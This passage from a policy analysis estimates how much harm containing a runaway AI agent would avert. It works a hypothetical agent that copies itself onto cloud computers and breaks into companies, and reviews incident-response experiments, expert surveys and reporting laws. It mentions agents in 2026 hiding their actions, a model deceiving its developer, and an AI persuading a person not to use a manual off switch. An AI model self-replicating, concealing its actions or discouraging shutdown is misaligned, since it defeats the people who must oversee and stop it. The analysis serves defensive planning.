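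For the tenth incident, Gruetzemacher relies on physical limits instead of secrecy. His examples include robots that stop working unless they regularly receive authorisation from equipment under human control, and power stations with a manual shutdown that no software can override. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, another forum post, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also protect against people who misused an obedient one. Gruetzemacher adds that credible defences might deter an AI from attempting takeover, which would be a reason to publish parts of the plan. An AI cannot operate a manual switch just because it knows the switch exists, but it might persuade the person beside the switch not to use it.

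## A worked estimate for containing an AI incident

The published emergency plans give no figure for the share of harm that containing an AI incident would avert. The hypothetical incident below, in which all the numbers are invented, shows what calculating that share would require.

An AI agent copies itself onto rented cloud computers and uses them to break into companies. If nobody responds, the incident ends after 72 hours, when the agent's stolen passwords expire, and causes 1,000 units of harm in total. Responders finish containing the agent at 48 hours, about as long as Hugging Face took to lock out OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

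### Four harm curves

Containment at 48 hours can avert only the harm of the last 24 hours. We assume for now that containment reaches every copy, works perfectly and does no damage itself. The averted share is then the share of the harm that was still to come (t in the formula), which depends on how the harm builds up.

If a fixed number of copies break into companies at a constant pace, a third of the harm occurs in the last day. If the copies multiply, the total harm may double at regular intervals. Locking down 24 hours earlier would then avert a share of the harm equal to A = 1 − 2^(−d/T), where d is the 24 hours gained and T is the doubling time.

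A theft could follow the opposite pattern, with the agent taking the most valuable data first. In the table's version, half of the remaining harm happens every six hours, so only 1/256 of the total is left after 48 hours.

| How harm builds up | Contained at 24 hours | At 36 hours | At 48 hours | At 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 67% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Total doubles every 24 hours | 75% | 65% | 50% | 29% |
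| Total doubles every 6 hours | 99.6% | 98% | 94% | 75% |
| Mostly early, remainder halves every 6 hours | 6% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Finishing the response at 36 or 60 hours instead of 48 changes the share of harm averted by at most 21 percentage points, whichever curve applies. Across the curves, that share ranges from under 1 percent to 94 percent. An analyst who knows the exact response time but has guessed the curve therefore knows very little about how much harm the response would avert.

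The estimate also depends on exactly how the curve is defined. The table assumes that the total harm so far doubles every day. If instead the incident starts with no harm and the harm done per hour doubles every day, containment at 48 hours averts 57 percent of the harm rather than 50 percent.

Even if investigators found after the incident that the agent had done 100 units of harm by the time containment took effect, that would not settle how much harm containment averted.

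| How harm builds up | Harm by 24 hours | Harm by 48 hours | Baseline at 72 hours | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Total doubles every 24 hours | 50 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Total doubles every 6 hours | 6 | 100 | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| Mostly early | 94 | 100 | 100.4 | 0.4 |

The largest estimate of harm averted is about 4,000 times the smallest, although the harm that happened is the same in all four. Measurements at 24 and 48 hours would rule out some curves but couldn't distinguish steady harm from daily doubling. Adding a measurement at 12 hours would distinguish them, because the harm by then would be 25 units if it were steady and 35 if it were doubling daily.

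Measurements taken before containment cannot show whether growth would have continued without it. An agent that spreads quickly may run out of vulnerable computers. If the six-hour doubling had stopped at 54 hours and the agent had then done no more damage, the baseline would be 200 units instead of 1,600, and the averted share would be 50 percent instead of 94 percent.

The daily count of the agents' actions in the July attack is the best evidence on a real curve, but nobody has published a running total of the damage.

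### Copies that survive

Containment may also miss some copies. If 1 percent survive and double every six hours, they need log2(100), or about 6.6, doublings to regain their former number, which takes about 40 hours.

In the original incident this hardly matters, because the passwords expire 24 hours after containment. By then the surviving copies, doubling every six hours, have reached only 16 percent of the number at hour 48. They add about 9 units of harm, which lowers the averted share from 94 to 93 percent. If the survivors have found new passwords, they keep multiplying past hour 72 and by hour 88 are as numerous as the copies were at hour 48, so responders have gained 40 hours but have not ended the incident.

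For a surviving share s, the time gained is

delay = T × log2(1/s)

If the copies double every six hours, removing 99 percent of them delays their return to the original number by 40 hours, and removing 99.9 percent delays it by 60 hours. Each further tenfold cut in the surviving copies adds only another 20 hours. Slower growth helps much more, because if the copies double once a day, the 1 percent that survive need almost a week to recover.

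Repeated clean-ups can still shrink the number of copies over time if each one removes more than 1 − 2^(−g/T) of them, where g is the time between clean-ups and T is the doubling time. If the copies double every six hours, a daily clean-up has to remove more than 94 percent, and one every two days has to remove more than 99.6 percent. Removing 99 percent each time is therefore enough if responders return every day, but not if they return every other day. This assumes that later clean-ups work as well as the first, which is optimistic because the surviving copies are probably the hardest to find.

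There is little evidence on how many copies a real clean-up would miss. The first attempts at containment in July 2026 were incomplete, but the published accounts don't include the share of copies that survived.

### The full estimate

A fuller estimate adds the other factors from the gas example. Suppose that containment could affect 90 percent of the harm (r), since some of it comes from stolen data that criminals will sell whatever happens to the agent. The owners of 80 percent of the affected computers receive and obey a request to shut them down (c). The clean-up removes 99 percent of the copies on those computers (e), and the shutdowns themselves cause 30 units of harm, or 3 percent of the baseline (k). Then

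A = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99 × t − 0.03

The averted share is 21 percent if harm accrues steadily, 33 percent if it doubles daily and 64 percent if it doubles every six hours. If most of the harm comes early, the averted share is −3 percent, because the shutdowns do more harm than the little they prevent.

The next table varies one input at a time. It assumes that someone able to act recognises the incident at 30 hours, and that deciding on containment and carrying it out takes another 18 hours.

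| Change | Daily doubling | Six-hour doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 64% |
| Detection 12 hours earlier | 43% | 67% |
| Detection 12 hours later | 18% | 50% |
| Coverage of 95% | 39% | 76% |
| Coverage of 50% | 19% | 39% |
| No response-caused harm | 36% | 67% |
| Response-caused harm of 200 units | 16% | 47% |

The curve also determines which other input matters most. With daily doubling, the range is 25 points wide for detection and 20 for coverage. With six-hour doubling, it is 17 points for detection and 38 for coverage, because most of the harm is still to come at 48 hours. Gaining another 12 hours therefore averts little more, but nearly all the harm to computers that nobody shuts down happens after the 48-hour mark.

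### Evidence on detection, coverage and side effects

The evidence is best for detection lag because several incidents disclosed in 2026 have known dates, although these incidents may not be typical. A developer as slow to detect the problem as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face case would avert none of the harm from a 72-hour incident.

Some failures are also hard to notice. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. The detection lag could then last until a customer complains.

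To estimate coverage, an analyst needs to know where the agents run and who can stop them. Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same model providers, cloud companies or tools. They report that three model providers account for over 80 percent of the market and three cloud companies for about 60 percent of the computing that agents use. A fault at one provider could therefore affect thousands of businesses. This concentration might also make containment easier, since a few companies could cut off most agents, but they couldn't cut off an agent that runs a stolen or openly published model on somebody else's hardware.

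We have the least evidence about harm caused by the response itself. No public account of a 2026 incident gives the cost of the containment measures. Unplanned cloud outages could serve as a guide to the cost of a deliberate shutdown, though a deliberate one may allow some warning.

### Automatic response in software agents

The most detailed measurements of detection and efficacy come from experiments on a much smaller scale. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested Agent Incident Response (AIR), a system that uses short rules in ordinary English to make software agents respond to their own mistakes. Each rule names the tool that triggers a check, the condition that counts as an incident, and the response. For example, after the agent runs code, a rule may tell it to check whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, the agent deletes the copy, looks for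 others and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans.

Xiao and colleagues gave risky tasks to three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one controlled a simulated household robot, and one used a web browser. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the agent had corrected it. The table gives totals across all categories of risk.

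| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Put right | Average time to check and respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 that could be | 17 seconds |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 31 seconds |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 38 seconds |

The code agent fixed every incident that could be fixed, but the harm was irreversible in 18 of the 25 categories. For example, an agent can't take back a file it has posted online. The 18 categories account for 445 of the 567 incidents, so the agent fixed only 22 percent of the total. In the formula, e was 100 percent and r was 22 percent.

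On coding tasks, the new rules helped more than the clean-up could. When Xiao and colleagues had the agent repeat 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. The rules avert harm in future incidents but not in the one that prompted them.

Instructions written in advance also helped. When the researchers removed them and left the agent to work out its own clean-up, its success rate on incidents it detected fell from 92 to 81 percent for the household robot and from 98 to 77 percent for the browser. Responses also took about 30 percent longer. This gives some support to writing emergency plans before an incident, although the responders were software agents, not people in a crisis.

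None of 85 safe tasks set off a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent, which would be a nuisance for an agent that carries out thousands of tasks a day. The checks also made safe tasks take 40 to 44 percent longer.

Using these rates in the estimate for the 72-hour incident would be a mistake, because AIR relies on the agent to inspect its own work and carry out the clean-up. An agent that was hiding its actions, as some did in July 2026, could report that nothing was wrong. The researchers also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the system had rules for those risks in advance. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection ranged from 85 to 96 percent, and some rules called for impossible steps, such as restoring a deleted file.

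The experiments also involved one agent at a time, with no copies spreading to other companies. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing their times with those for security breaches, which are often days or months. A 17-second response covers one step by one agent and doesn't include finding out which companies are affected or persuading them to turn off their machines.

Automation could still shorten part of a large response. If it removed all 18 hours between recognition and containment in the hypothetical incident, the averted share with daily doubling would rise from 33 to 47 percent. The 30 hours before recognition would remain unless someone had already written a rule covering the agent's behavior.

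### What experts and insurers can add

Without measurements, analysts often turn to expert opinion. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report a RAND Delphi study in which 24 American experts answered questions over three rounds. The experts rated 11 kinds of law and policy by how well they might encourage developers to make a catastrophe less likely. They were not very optimistic about any of them, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising, and strict measures such as mandatory audits the least.

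These ratings concern the probability of a catastrophe, not the share of harm that a response would avert once it had begun, so they can't supply any factor in the formula. The experts answered in January and February 2025, well before the incidents of 2026. The disclosure they favoured would still help analysts collect data to estimate the other inputs.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more directly about response. They had 14 experts score possible projects for importance and seven others score the effort required, then counted the existing efforts on each project. They combined the results as

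cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Writing frameworks and playbooks for responding to AI incidents ranked third on the experts' list of cost-effective priorities, with a score of 1.00. Its importance score was only 11.5, while the tenth most important project scored 35.2. The experts evidently saw playbooks as a fairly cheap improvement, but not as one of the most important projects.

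A single expert's opinion can change the scores considerably because Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. If all 14 experts rated playbooks, one of them changing a 4 to a 5 would raise the cost-effectiveness score from 1.00 to about 1.56, enough to overtake the project in second place. The score is also not a percentage, so planners can't use it to estimate how much harm a playbook would avert. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing playbooks in exercises before organisations adopt them widely, and those tests could produce the missing numbers for harm averted.

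Insurers don't have those numbers either, though they have a financial reason to want them. Trout and colleagues describe a market that lacks shared data on losses, records of how much AI risk each insurer already covers, and models of AI catastrophes. Specialist teams that could contain an AI failure for a customer are only beginning to appear. Even when losses lead to insurance claims, the data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the technology has changed. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in persuading others to build this market, but exaggerating the lack of data would be awkward for an insurer.

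Estimates may still be possible without loss records. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite very little data, partly because they employed engineers and inspected plants closely. Inspections can show whether an off switch works, but they are less useful for predicting how fast an agent will spread between companies.

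The reachable share, r, also depends on which losses insurers count. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion, of which $56 billion was direct loss of life and property. They attribute most of the total to fear and its effect on consumers. If an AI incident had the same pattern, and containment could prevent direct damage but not the loss of confidence, r would be at most 37 percent. A quick and visible success might also calm people, which would raise r.

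### Incident reports as a source of data

New reporting laws could eventually fill some of these gaps. California's law on advanced AI models has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also contains reporting duties for high-risk uses of AI and for providers of general-purpose models.

| Place | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
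| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or law enforcement if the threat is imminent |
| New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| European Union | Under the voluntary code, two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach | Regulators |

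The California deadlines come from a bill analysis written for the California State Assembly. The main New York deadline comes from a legal briefing, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California's deadlines apply only when an incident has definitely taken place, while New York's also applies when a company reasonably believes one has. New York's rule could produce reports sooner, since a company often suspects an incident long before it is sure.

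None of these deadlines would help to contain the hypothetical incident. A developer that recognised it at hour 30 and had 24 hours to report could wait until hour 54, six hours after containment. With 72 hours to report, it could wait until hour 102, more than a day after the incident was over. The reports would be useful for what analysts learned from them afterwards.

The required reports may not provide much of the information this estimate needs. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a way for developers to report four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York's list is the same, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. Comparing the incident and report dates would give an upper limit on the detection lag. The description might mention the damage or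 the number of systems affected, but the four items don't include how the harm grew, how many systems the response reached, how many copies survived or what the response cost.

The reports will also cover only some incidents. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives New York's definition of an incident, which includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so it might not have qualified. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and few incidents will come close to that. Small incidents that a company stops early would be the most useful for estimating how well containment works, but companies have little legal reason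 to report them.

Outside analysts may not see the reports. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain California's reports through records requests, and companies may remove what they consider trade secrets even from the versions that legislators and the governor receive. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). New York's annual reports begin in 2028, according to the wiki article. Trout and colleagues note that much of the data in the European Union will go only to regulators.

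They propose a more detailed shared database, with start and end dates, estimated losses, causes, and logs of what the agent did. The dates and a total loss would give H1, the harm that happened, but not the curve. Analysts could draw the curve up to containment from the logs if the logs recorded when each loss occurred. Adding the times of the first alert, its recognition and the shutdown would let analysts distinguish a delay in raising the alarm from a delay in deciding what to do.

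Companies could check several inputs without waiting for a disaster or a new law.

| Input | Evidence in 2026 | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm curve | Action counts from one well-recorded attack, no running total of harm | Record harm at three or more times in each incident, and let test outbreaks run their course on an isolated network |
| Reachable share | AIR's code tests, where 78% of incidents were irreversible | Sort the losses in past incidents by whether stopping the agent would have prevented them |
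| Detection lag | Dates of a few disclosed incidents | Plant harmless test incidents without warning staff, and time their recognition |
| Coverage | Market shares of the largest providers | Send a practice shutdown request and count the systems that stop |
| Efficacy and surviving copies | 91–100% success in AIR's tests on small, reversible incidents, no count from a large one | Hide harmless marked programs on a network and count how many the clean-up misses |
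| Response-caused harm | Slower tasks in AIR's tests, no published costs from real containment | Measure losses during planned shutdowns and accidental outages |
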